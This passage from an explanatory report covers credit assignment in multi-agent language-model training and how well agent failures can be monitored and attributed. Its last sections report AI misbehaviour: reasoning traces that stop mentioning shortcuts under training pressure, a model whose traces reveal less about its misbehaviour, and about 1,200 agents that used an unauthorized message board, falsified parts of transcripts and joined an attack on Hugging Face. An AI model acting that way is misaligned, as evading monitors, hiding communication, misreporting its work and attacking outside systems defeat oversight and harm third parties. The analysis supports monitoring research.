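where R is the team's score. If the agent has one adjustable weight, s is positive when raising that weight would make the agent's chosen action more likely, and negative when it would make the action less likely. Making some actions more likely must make others less likely, so s averages zero.

Suppose that the score is a sum of n contributions, R = X₁ + … + Xₙ, and that each contribution depends on only one agent. The contributions are independent, average zero and have variance σ². For the first agent,

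average of g = average of s × X₁.

The other agents' contributions drop out because they have nothing to do with s. The useful signal is therefore the same in a team of any size. But the variance of the estimate is

Var(g) = Var(s × X₁) + (n − 1)σ² × average of s².

The second term comes from the other agents and grows with their number. Averaging over m attempts divides the variance by m, so an agent in a large team of n agents needs roughly n times as many attempts to learn as accurately as it would alone.

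Suppose each agent chooses between a good action, which adds 1 to the score, and a bad one, which subtracts 1, and currently picks each half of the time. With the usual formula for turning a weight into a probability, s is 1/2 for the good action and −1/2 for the bad one. The signal is then 1/2, and the variance is (n − 1)/4.

| Team size | Variance of one estimate | Attempts needed for a typical error of a tenth of the signal | Chance that a batch of 16 attempts favors the bad action |
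|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 100 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.25 | 900 | 8% |
| 100 | 24.75 | 9,900 | 33% |

This calculation holds only if the contributions average zero. If each averaged 1, the score would average n, which would add a term to the variance that grows with n². Training algorithms avoid this by subtracting a *baseline* from the score, such as the average score of other attempts at the same problem. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proves that subtracting a baseline leaves the average estimate unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

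Deshmukh and colleagues also find that the variance grows in proportion to team size under MA-GRPO, a method that gives every agent the shared reward. Real scores often have an upper limit, however. If a score were the average of the agents' contributions instead of their sum, its variance would fall as the team grew, but each agent's effect on it would fall faster, so that effect would be just as hard to detect in the noise as it is with a sum.

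### How far this resembles the economic result

In the example, the signal from one attempt is 1/√(n − 1) times the size of the noise. As n grows, a team member's pivotal probability, the chance that their contribution decides whether the group meets its target, falls at almost the same rate as this ratio. Both fall because of the other members' independent luck.

Each time an employer pays people based on a noisy result, it has to compensate them for the risk or leave them a rent. A developer training AI agents doesn't have to compensate anyone, and it can remove as much of the noise as it wants by running more attempts, which takes more computing time.

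By running more attempts, a developer can also learn what each agent contributed, which a principal usually can't learn from a human team's total output, however often they observe it. The developer can record every agent's action, and these actions vary at random between attempts. Over many attempts, the team's score will be higher on average when a given agent chose the good action than when it didn't, and the difference measures that agent's contribution.

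A shared reward also avoids dilution, because every agent receives a full copy of the score. The shared reward would still work if the developer subtracted each agent's computing costs from its copy, as long as the agent's messages didn't raise other agents' costs. But if ten agents each received a tenth of the score and paid their own computing costs in full, each would stop working when further computing cost more than a tenth of what it added to the score. Without computing costs, dividing the score by ten would shrink the signal and the noise equally, and larger training steps would make up for it.

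### Difference rewards

A *difference reward* is the team's score minus the score it would have had if one agent had taken a default action:

Dᵢ = R(all actual actions) − R(the same actions, but with a default for agent i).

When the score is a sum, the other agents' contributions cancel out of D. If the default in the earlier example is the bad action, D is 2 when the agent chooses the good action and 0 when it chooses the bad one. The signal is still 0.5, but the variance is now 0.25 regardless of team size, so an agent in a team of 100 needs 100 attempts instead of 9,900 to reach the accuracy in the table.

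To train all 100 agents with difference rewards, the developer has to score each attempt once as it happened and once more for each agent's default. That makes 10,100 scores for 100 attempts, slightly more than the 9,900 needed with the shared reward. Difference rewards therefore save work only if each comparison takes less work than a new attempt.

When agents' contributions interact, each agent's credit also depends on which alternative the result is compared with. Suppose a program passes 90% of its tests if the coder and the checker both do good work, 80% if only the coder does, 60% if only the checker does, and 20% if neither does. The table shows several ways to credit them when both do good work.

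| What the calculation compares good work with | Coder's credit | Checker's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Poor work by the same agent | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Poor work by the same agent, averaged over good and poor work by the other | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| The agent's usual work, if half of it is good | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| The agent's usual work, if 90% of it is good | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the credits add up to 0.40, although the two agents together raised the score by 0.70. Each gets little credit because the other would have made up for part of its poor work. The credits in the last two rows shrink as an agent improves. That suits training, because an agent that nearly always does good work has little left to learn, but a worker paid this way would earn less as their work improved.

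The choice of default matters less for training one agent than for comparing several. A fixed default subtracts the same amount from the credit for every action an agent might have taken, so the choice of default doesn't change which of those actions gets the most credit, though it can change which agent gets the most. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) therefore treats credits based on different reference actions as different quantities, and proposes that researchers state which one they are estimating.

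These ideas are older than language models. In 2001, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied rewards that subtract a baseline depending only on the other agents' actions. One of these rewards, aristocrat utility, compares an agent's action with its usual behavior. COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a separate network, called a critic, to predict what the team would have scored if one agent had acted differently. MADDPG, from 2017, also uses critics that take every agent's actions as input during training. These methods suited agents with short lists of possible actions. Ten agents with four possible actions each already have about a million combinations, and a language model's action can be an entire message.

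### Removing an agent

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* applies a difference reward, under the name CCPO, to two language models that solve mathematics problems. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Solver also tries the problem without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward combines the two scores. Every joint attempt requires one extra Solver attempt and one extra answer check.

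The table compares this method with a shared reward on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model used for both roles | Shared reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0% | 79.4% |

The gains amount to between 5 and 11 more correct answers out of 500. Across all tests in this comparison, CCPO did better than the shared reward in 13 cases and worse in five. In one of those five, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 scored 45% on a set of competition problems, down from 57.5% with the shared reward. With a second training algorithm, CCPO did better in seven cases, worse in five and equally well in three. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* reports only one training run per setting, so much of this variation could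 be due to chance. It also doesn't give the shared reward the same amount of computing as CCPO.

It is also unclear why scoring the Solver without the Thinker should help training. The proof shows that the Solver's score alone can be a better baseline than none, but the training algorithm already subtracts a baseline, the average score of several attempts at the same problem. The Solver's separate attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so it can't show which of the Thinker's messages was better, and random variation in its score adds noise. It does show whether having a Thinker was useful at all. When the researchers removed the Thinker from three of the trained teams, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points.

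SEPO, another method from the same work, has the two models rate themselves and each other, and uses the ratings to adjust a reward based on the answer's correctness. It takes less computation because it needs no answer from the Solver alone, but its results were also mixed. A model trained this way might learn to rate itself favorably rather than accurately, so SEPO limits how much the ratings can change the reward.

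### Replaying the conversation

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not the value of what it wrote. Removal also changes what later agents read, and extra attempts don't correct for this. Their method, C3, instead replaces one message with another that the same agent might have written:

1. It records the conversation up to the message.
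2. It has the agent write several alternatives at that point.
3. It lets the rest of the team continue from each alternative, several times if the budget allows, and scores the results.
4. Each alternative's credit is its average score minus the average score of the others.

In a two-agent team, a ranking based on four continuations for each alternative correlated at 0.69 with one based on 16 new continuations. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29. Two rankings based on 16 continuations each correlated at only 0.73, so there was little room to improve on 0.69.

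Chen and colleagues then used C3 to train a pair of models, each based on Qwen3-4B, to solve mathematics problems. Averaged over five training runs, the pair scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% when trained with a shared reward and 69.3% with a critic. The repeated runs make this the strongest evidence for any of the methods here. The gain almost disappeared on two easier sets of problems, where the shared reward already achieved 93% and 96%. In a second test that allowed longer answers, C3 raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the critic. Shared-reward training became unstable, and each method was run only once.

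C3 required little extra computation in this team. All three methods used eight attempts per problem, but C3 wrote only two versions of the first agent's message and continued each four times, so it needed 10 messages instead of the 16 in eight separate attempts. Longer chains require more computation because the developer has more messages to evaluate and more of the conversation to regenerate. Chen and colleagues also compared how C3 ranked the alternatives for the first message using each half of the continuations. The table shows how consistent these rankings were, with a value of 1 meaning the two halves always agreed on the order.

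| Team | Consistency of the ranking | Continuations needed to credit every message |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.64 | 32 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.16 | 48 |
| Conversation of 4 turns | 0.46 | 64 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.15 | 80 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.01 | 160 |

Chen and colleagues show that the noise in each credit depends on the number of continuations and on how much the scores vary after the message, with no separate term for team size. The main problem in the longest chain was a weaker signal, since the true differences between alternative first messages had a variance of only 0.003 in the chain of ten, compared with 0.077 in the chain of two. Ranking the first message as consistently in the long chain as in the short one would take roughly 50 times as many continuations. These might not be worth running, because the choice of first message hardly matters when the differences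 are so small. The four-turn conversation also gave more consistent rankings than the chain of three, so what each agent does can matter more than how many agents there are.

A replay gives the correct credit on average only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results and memory contents. Zhang's survey gives an example in which the record omits a switch that is on half the time. The agent always acts when the switch is on and waits when it is off, and every attempt succeeds. Acting may be essential when the switch is on and harmless when it is off, in which case it raises the average score. Or it may be unnecessary when the switch is on and disastrous when it is off, in which case it lowers the average score. The record would look the same in both cases.

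### Estimating credit from existing attempts

Deshmukh and colleagues propose COSAC, which avoids scoring any extra attempts. It uses a batch of ordinary attempts to fit a statistical model that predicts the team's score from the agents' actions. The agents then generate alternative continuations, and the model predicts their scores. Because language models rarely write the same message twice, COSAC first groups similar messages and treats each group as one action.

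Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on simulated teams in which they knew the true contributions. The table shows how far each method fell short of the best attainable reward, on a normalized scale, when all could request the same number of scores.

| Team size | Shared reward | Replay (C3) | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.244 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.255 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.102 |

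Replay assigned credit much more accurately than the shared reward did, but it used scores for comparisons, which left fewer for training. Its poor result here doesn't contradict its success with Chen and colleagues' pair of models, where it split the same eight attempts differently without needing more. The shared reward did only slightly worse with ten agents than with two. So a large increase in the variance of the gradient estimates can cause a much smaller loss in learning.

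The tests with language models were small. In one, four copies of Qwen3-0.6B answered ten science questions, and the reward depended on whether they agreed on the correct answer. COSAC raised the average reward during training from 0.66 to 0.72. When the reward depended on each agent's own answer, the shared reward did slightly better than COSAC, at 0.92 compared with 0.90, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

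In the other test, which used the team of a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer, COSAC raised the average score during training from 0.87 to 0.95. Deshmukh and colleagues call this result borderline (p = 0.051). One of the ten programming tasks accounted for 81% of the gain, and the two methods reached the same final score in 22 of 30 runs. COSAC mostly helped the team learn faster. It required no extra program tests, but the models had to write four extra continuations for each agent in every attempt.

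COSAC can do worse than a shared reward if its statistical model is wrong. In the game where two players score by both choosing odd or both choosing even numbers, a version that gave each player's action a separate value fell 0.144 short of the best reward, while training on the shared reward fell 0.104 short. A version that also gave each pair of actions a value reduced the shortfall to 0.084. Modeling pairs is easy in this game because there are only 16, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more agents and kinds of message.

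### Shapley values

A Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over every possible group of colleagues. The second row of the coder and checker table uses this method, with poor work standing in for an absent agent. The credits there add up to 0.70, the full improvement that the two agents made together. In general, an agent's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

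where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include agent i, |S| is the size of the group and v is its score. The fraction gives every order in which the agents could join the team the same weight.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* proposes to train language models this way. To find out how a smaller group would have done, the developer replays the conversation up to the first message from an agent left out of that group. The remaining agents then write new messages, and a default response fills each of the missing agent's turns. A full calculation needs a score for every possible group, of which there are 8 with three agents and 1,024 with ten. A judge then labels each message to divide an agent's credit among its messages. The paper has no experimental results yet, so it doesn't show whether this method works better than a shared reward.

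Shapley values divide the score exactly, as budget balance requires, but training doesn't need this. Dividing the score this way can even reward an agent for choices that lower the team's score, because the agent also gets credit for how well it would do without its colleagues. Suppose the coder in the example could write a rougher draft that passes 95% of the tests after good checking but only 50% without it. The team would do better with this draft, yet the coder's Shapley value would fall from 0.45 to about 0.33. A difference reward with a fixed default would favor the rougher draft.

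Few researchers have tested methods this detailed on teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* collected 84 works up to May 2026, and only one of them, C3, explicitly compared individual messages with alternatives to estimate what each contributed.

### Lazy agents

When a team learns from a shared reward, one agent may end up doing almost nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied this in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. They take turns, and both are rewarded for the correctness of the final answer. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers hid one of the agent's messages from the model and recorded how much this changed the model's predictions for the next message.

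Before training, both agents had considerable influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and it often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by three problems, from 75.0% to 74.4%. Training raised the pair's average across seven sets of problems from 50.2% to 52.0%, but a single model trained alone reached 55.1%.

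Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness partly to the training formula, which divides each attempt's effect by its number of turns. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the shorter attempt and 1/4 in the longer one, so training reinforces the shorter attempt's turns more strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent were shorter, so their turns got more weight.

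The same weights apply when the team fails, so each turn in the shorter of two failed attempts receives the larger penalty, although they claim that the shorter attempt receives a smaller one. The formula therefore encourages short conversations when the team succeeds and discourages them when it fails, and its overall effect depends on how often the team succeeds.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, stops dividing by the number of turns and adds a reward for influential messages. It also trains the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helps. It measures influence by averaging over similar messages in the existing attempts. This requires no new attempts, but the model has to recalculate its predictions with each message hidden. The pair's average rose to 58.4%, and a pair of larger models improved from 57.2% to 62.5%. Part of the advantage may come from more stable training,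 since ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Rewarding influence is also risky, because a misleading message can change what comes next as much as a helpful one.

### Free riding or a poor learning signal?

An agent free rides when it could help the team but does better for itself by not helping. Free riding can't explain what happened in ReMA. The planner and the reasoner are the same model with different instructions, so training changes a single set of weights. Both roles also receive the full reward for a correct answer, and neither loses anything by doing more work. A more useful message from the reasoner would have raised its own reward as much as the planner's.

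In other systems, developers could look for the cause by replacing a lazy message with a useful one, perhaps from a stronger model, and letting the team continue. They could also repeat the training with many more attempts in each update. The explanations predict different results:

| Cause of the laziness | Team's score after a useful message | Agent's own reward after a useful message | Effect of more attempts per update |
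|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Rises | Falls | Laziness remains |
| Noisy learning signal | Rises | Rises | Laziness fades |
| Biased training formula | Rises | Rises | Laziness remains |
| Team doesn't need the agent | Stays the same | Doesn't rise | Laziness remains |

The last case may be common when one model can already do the whole task. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* notes that a Solver sometimes does better alone than with a Thinker. In those cases, a Thinker that learned to write nothing would be helping.

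Zhang and colleagues instructed the trained ReMA agents not to give trivial responses, and accuracy on MATH500 rose from 74.4% to 75.6%. This suggests that the reasoning agent could contribute more than it did. To test the training formula, they kept the division by the number of turns and used the rest of Dr. MAMR unchanged. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3% to 47.9%, and it fell to 45.3% when they instead removed the reward for influence. The formula therefore seems to be only part of the reason the reasoning agent contributes less than it could. Noise could account for some of the rest, and training with more attempts per update would test this.

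Real free riding could still arise in training if a developer rewarded agents individually. For example, if training maximized each agent's own payoff in Malenfant's game, an agent whose share of the team's reward was too small would learn to keep its private reward instead of helping its partner. More accurate gradient estimates would only make it learn this sooner.

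## How well can the individual parts of an AI system be monitored?

Developers can record almost everything the parts of an AI system write and do, but they can't reliably tell from the record which part caused a failure. On the field's standard benchmark, good methods from 2026 identify the responsible agent in about 70% of failures and the exact step in about 45%.

### What a developer can see

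The developer of the planner, coder and checker team can use several kinds of evidence that employers rarely have about their staff:

- every message, with the exact text that each model had in front of it when it wrote the message
- every tool call, meaning a request that a model sends to another program, and the reply
- repeated runs, which restart the team from a saved point with one thing changed
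- reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, which some models write before they answer

Many logs leave out the text that each model received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures from three systems and had a language model search the records for the cause. With full records, the model identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. A coding agent that ignored a requirement may write the same program as one that never received it, so someone who sees only the outputs can't tell which happened.

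A client who buys components from several firms may see even less. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different principals and keep their own information private, so nobody has a full log of what the team did.

Repeated runs can also be less exact than they look. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots didn't include the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. The final score never changed, so a developer who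 compared only scores would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed script instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would affect a model's behavior.

### Why a complete log doesn't measure contribution

Suppose the planner leaves out a requirement and the coder follows the plan. The checker is supposed to compare the program with the original request, but it approves the program. The log contains all three messages, but which part of the system caused the failure depends on how "cause" is defined.

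Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which in this example is the planner's. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed an error it was responsible for catching. The first definition helps a developer find where the trouble began, and the second helps identify which safeguard failed. A client who pays separate firms for the planner and the checker would have to choose one of these definitions in the contract.

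People who read the same log often disagree too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps they thought had led to failure. Of all the marked steps, only 16% were marked by all three annotators, and 56% were marked by just one.

A log also records what happened before a failure, but not what would have happened otherwise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety test in which agents received harmful instructions by different routes. Replies from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the test's tasks used that route, so the first figure mostly reflects the test's design rather than any special danger from those replies.

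To show that a message caused a failure, a developer has to replay the run with a different message, as some of the training methods do.

### How accurately failures can be traced

MAST, by Mert Cemri and colleagues, is one of two 2025 studies that started much of this work. It classifies failures by type instead of identifying which part of the system caused them. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it derives 14 types of failure from 150 logs and reports that verification failures are also common in successful runs. A later count in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses a language model to label 1,642 logs from seven software frameworks.

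The types fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares in what appears to be an earlier, smaller version of the data: 42% for poor specification of the task or roles, 37% for misalignment between agents, and 21% for verification. Many of these failures would be hard to attribute to one agent. A developer may not need to identify the agent responsible, since changes to the design of whole systems brought improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%.

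The other study, by Zhang and colleagues, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems. Of these failures, 126 come from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, labeling the responsible agent and step. Before discussing the labels, each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

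The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the mistake in each log by reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained it. The best method for identifying the agent at fault averaged 53.5% accuracy, and a different method was best for identifying the step, at 14.2%. Random guessing would get about 21% and 12%.

The table compares those results with later ones. In each pair of percentages, the first is the accuracy on algorithm-generated teams and the second is the accuracy on Magentic-One. GPT-4o didn't have the correct answer to the team's task.

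| Method | Logs tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 126, 58 | 29%, 12% | 19%, 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 126, 58 | 51%, 53% | 14%, 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 126, 58 | 26%, 33% | 15%, 9% |
| GPT-4o with EMFA | 126, 58 | 67%, 74% | 50%, 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | 63, 28 | 65%, 68% | 52%, 36% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 63, 28 | 67%, 82% | 51%, 36% |

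*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a procedure for finding which agent and step caused a failure. It traces information backward from the wrong answer, looks for agents stuck in loops, and picks up to four suspicious steps. A model then judges which correction would have prevented the failure, without rerunning the system. Weighted by the number of logs, EMFA finds the right agent in 69% of failures and the right step in 45%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 65% and 41% for another method on the same 184 failures.

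The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Judging from the percentages, the study used 63 and 28 logs. On 28 logs, a score of 36% is 10 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 54%. That interval is too wide to rank these models against EMFA, but newer models seem to have made much of the improvement that EMFA's more elaborate procedure gave GPT-4o.

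Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activity contains more information about the failing step than their answers do. For Qwen 7B, a simple classifier that used this activity as input picked the right step in 48% of the algorithm-generated logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. The classifier was trained on labeled examples, so part of its advantage may come from having learned where mistakes usually occur.

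Finding the step that caused a failure is harder in long logs. In the original Who&When tests, all three methods had close to zero accuracy on logs of 93 to 130 steps. Chen and colleagues found the right step for only 8% of Magentic-One failures that began in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. An early mistake may become visible only after many other agents have built on it.

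Greater accuracy can also require many more tokens. On the Magentic-One logs, showing GPT-4o the whole log used about 17,000 tokens per failure and found the right step 4% of the time. A combination of two methods used about 149,000 tokens and found it 12% of the time.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reduces the cost by tracing the handoffs between agents backward from the result and replacing repeated text with references. The paper tests two models on Who&When and on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures that average 156 steps. In each test, CoLFA was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best rival and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. *StepFinder* (2026) saves money by using a language model only to turn the text into numbers, which a smaller program then analyzes.

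A monitor that is often wrong about single failures can still help find patterns across many. When Zhang and colleagues added up the verdicts on Magentic-One, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve, but it wouldn't justify withholding a supplier's payment for one run.

### False alarms when faults are rare

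Who&When contains only failed runs, so a model taking the test does not have to detect whether something went wrong. A monitor in everyday use reads mostly sound work, so its false alarms matter as much as its ability to find faults.

Suppose a team completes 10,000 runs, of which 1% contain a fault. The monitor flags 90% of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
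| Faulty | 100 | 90 |
| Sound | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are correct. If the client fined a supplier for every flag, 85% of the fines would be for sound work.

Checking each step separately makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will flag at least one step in 92% of faultless 50-step runs. The method that showed GPT-4o one step at a time stopped at the first step it judged mistaken. With this false-alarm rate, it would reach a real mistake at step 26 only 28% of the time, which may help explain why its accuracy fell sharply on long logs.

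A developer who knows the monitor's error rates can still estimate how common faults are. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of errors in labeled images, uses the formula

fault rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. However, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in its inputs. If the developer believed the false-alarm rate was 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. The correction also applies only to the total, so it can't show which flags are wrong.

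### Monitors that share the agents' mistakes

A second monitor could check the flagged runs. If it had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 77% of the confirmed flags would be correct. If it instead repeated half of the first monitor's false alarms, only about 25% of the confirmed flags would be correct.

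A monitor built on the same model as the agents it checks may share their mistakes. Both learned from the same data, so they may lack the same fact or misread a request in the same way. Suppose a coding agent writes 100 faulty programs and the monitor normally catches 90% of faulty programs. If the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it misses 10. If 40 of the programs are faulty because of a misreading that the monitor shares, it misses all 40 and a tenth of the other 60, or 46 in total.

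The break-even rule for individual monitoring assumes that measurement error is random. Averaging repeated checks reduces random errors but not a misreading that the checks share, so running the same checker ten times may produce ten confident approvals of the same faulty program. Tests that run the program, or a checker built on a different model, are more likely to catch the fault.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI judges share errors with the agents they judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested five ways of using a model to judge 931 recorded runs of agents that operate phones. It found runs that at least four of the five methods misjudged when they used the same model, so changing a model's instructions doesn't always remove its mistakes. This result shows that judges can share errors with one another, but it doesn't show that they share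 errors with the agents.

The Who&When results, however, suggest that monitoring agents with the same model that powers them isn't always a disadvantage. GPT-4o powered all the agents in the 126 algorithm-generated logs. When Liao and colleagues ran EMFA on those logs with four different models, GPT-4o found the right step 50% of the time, compared with about 40% for the other three. Liao and colleagues may have designed EMFA around GPT-4o, which would hide the effect of shared errors.

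### Monitoring everything or auditing a sample

Full monitoring costs more than random audits, but not necessarily more per fault found. The table uses the same 10,000 runs with 100 faults. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a person makes no mistakes and takes as long per run as the Who&When experts did, and that the monitor uses 17,000 tokens per run.

| Method | Faults found | Hours of human work | Tokens |
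|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads every run | 100 | 4,580 | 0 |
| Monitor reads every run, person checks flags | 90 | 268 | 170 million |
| Monitor reads a random tenth, person checks flags | 9 | 27 | 17 million |
| A person reads 585 random runs | 6 | 268 | 0 |

Monitoring a tenth as many runs takes a tenth of the time and tokens and finds a tenth as many faults, so each fault found still takes about three hours and 1.9 million tokens. If the harm from a missed fault outweighs that time and token use, the developer should monitor every run. Otherwise, the developer needs some other reason to monitor even a sample.

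One reason to have a person read randomly chosen runs is to measure the fault rate. A person who reads 585 of them finds few faults but can estimate the rate without knowing any monitor's error rates. If the true rate is 1%, the estimate is typically off by 0.4 percentage points. The sample can also show whether the automated monitor misses a kind of fault it wasn't designed to find.

Audits can also deter a supplier from cutting corners. If the client audits 585 of the 10,000 runs, a supplier must stand to lose about 17 times what it saves by cheating to be deterred. If a monitor reads everything and detects 90% of cheating, the loss needs to be only 1.1 times the saving. The theorems on random auditing rely on such losses, which a model with fixed weights doesn't face. Auditing the model mainly helps the developer correct it, although the model might also behave differently if its prompt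 mentions the audit.

A developer can also screen everything with a check that uses little compute and investigate only what looks suspicious. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, in August 2026 OpenAI was expanding a system that combines classifiers that read a model's internal activity with automated investigators that work in several stages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, states that the company monitors all tool use by Astra's outside customers, at "significant compute cost". False alarms must be very rare at this scale, because even a rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag a thousand of every million runs with nothing wrong.

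### When a reasoning trace becomes a reward

Reasoning traces can reveal a problem that the final answer hides. A coding model might state in its trace that it wrote the program to pass the visible tests without solving the general problem. Lowering a model's reward in training whenever its trace mentions such shortcuts can make the trace useless for detecting them.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of runs and mentions it in nine-tenths of those, so a monitor flags 9% of all runs. After training that penalizes flagged traces, the monitor flags only 1%. Two very different changes could have produced this result:

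| | Runs with a shortcut | Share that the trace mentions | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| After: fewer shortcuts | 1.1% | 90% | 1% |
| After: fewer mentions | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Both changes earn the same reward, just as real work and manipulation did under individual pay, and the developer can't tell from the flag rate which one happened. To find out, the developer needs evidence that wasn't used to set the reward, such as hidden tests of the program.

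For this reason, OpenAI aims to keep reasoning traces away from the automated graders that help set rewards. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders nonetheless saw the traces during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI checked whether this had harmed monitoring and became less concerned about these particular incidents. The reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on the traces would make them less useful.

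Traces have since become less informative in Astra. Its system card describes a decrease in how far the trace "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*) and calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. OpenAI notes that its evidence of Astra being able to escape monitoring comes largely from tests in which the model was told to do so.

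This doesn't show that accidental grading caused the decline, because models can also become harder to read as they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) covers reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

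The decline also makes Astra's monitoring results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehavior but only 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if the two models misbehaved equally often. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was also better at staying within its authorized scope, so the improvement may well be real. But the drop in flags is weaker evidence of improvement than it would be if both models were equally easy to monitor.

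### Messages outside the approved channels

Even a complete record of the approved channels can miss what a team is doing. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and reported these details in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

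The investigators received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But the records lacked a small part of the activity, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The records were also far too long for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". The investigation used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, including some for experiments, or about $300 per transcript.

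The agents divided up work, shared results and gave one another assignments. A developer who assumed that they were isolated would have mistakenly treated their actions as 1,200 separate pieces of evidence. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues more generally that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because interactions can cause failures that no component shows by itself.

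Unlike the free riders in the economic theory, some of the agents also risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the others. A monitor that looked only for agents contributing too little to the group would have found nothing wrong with them.
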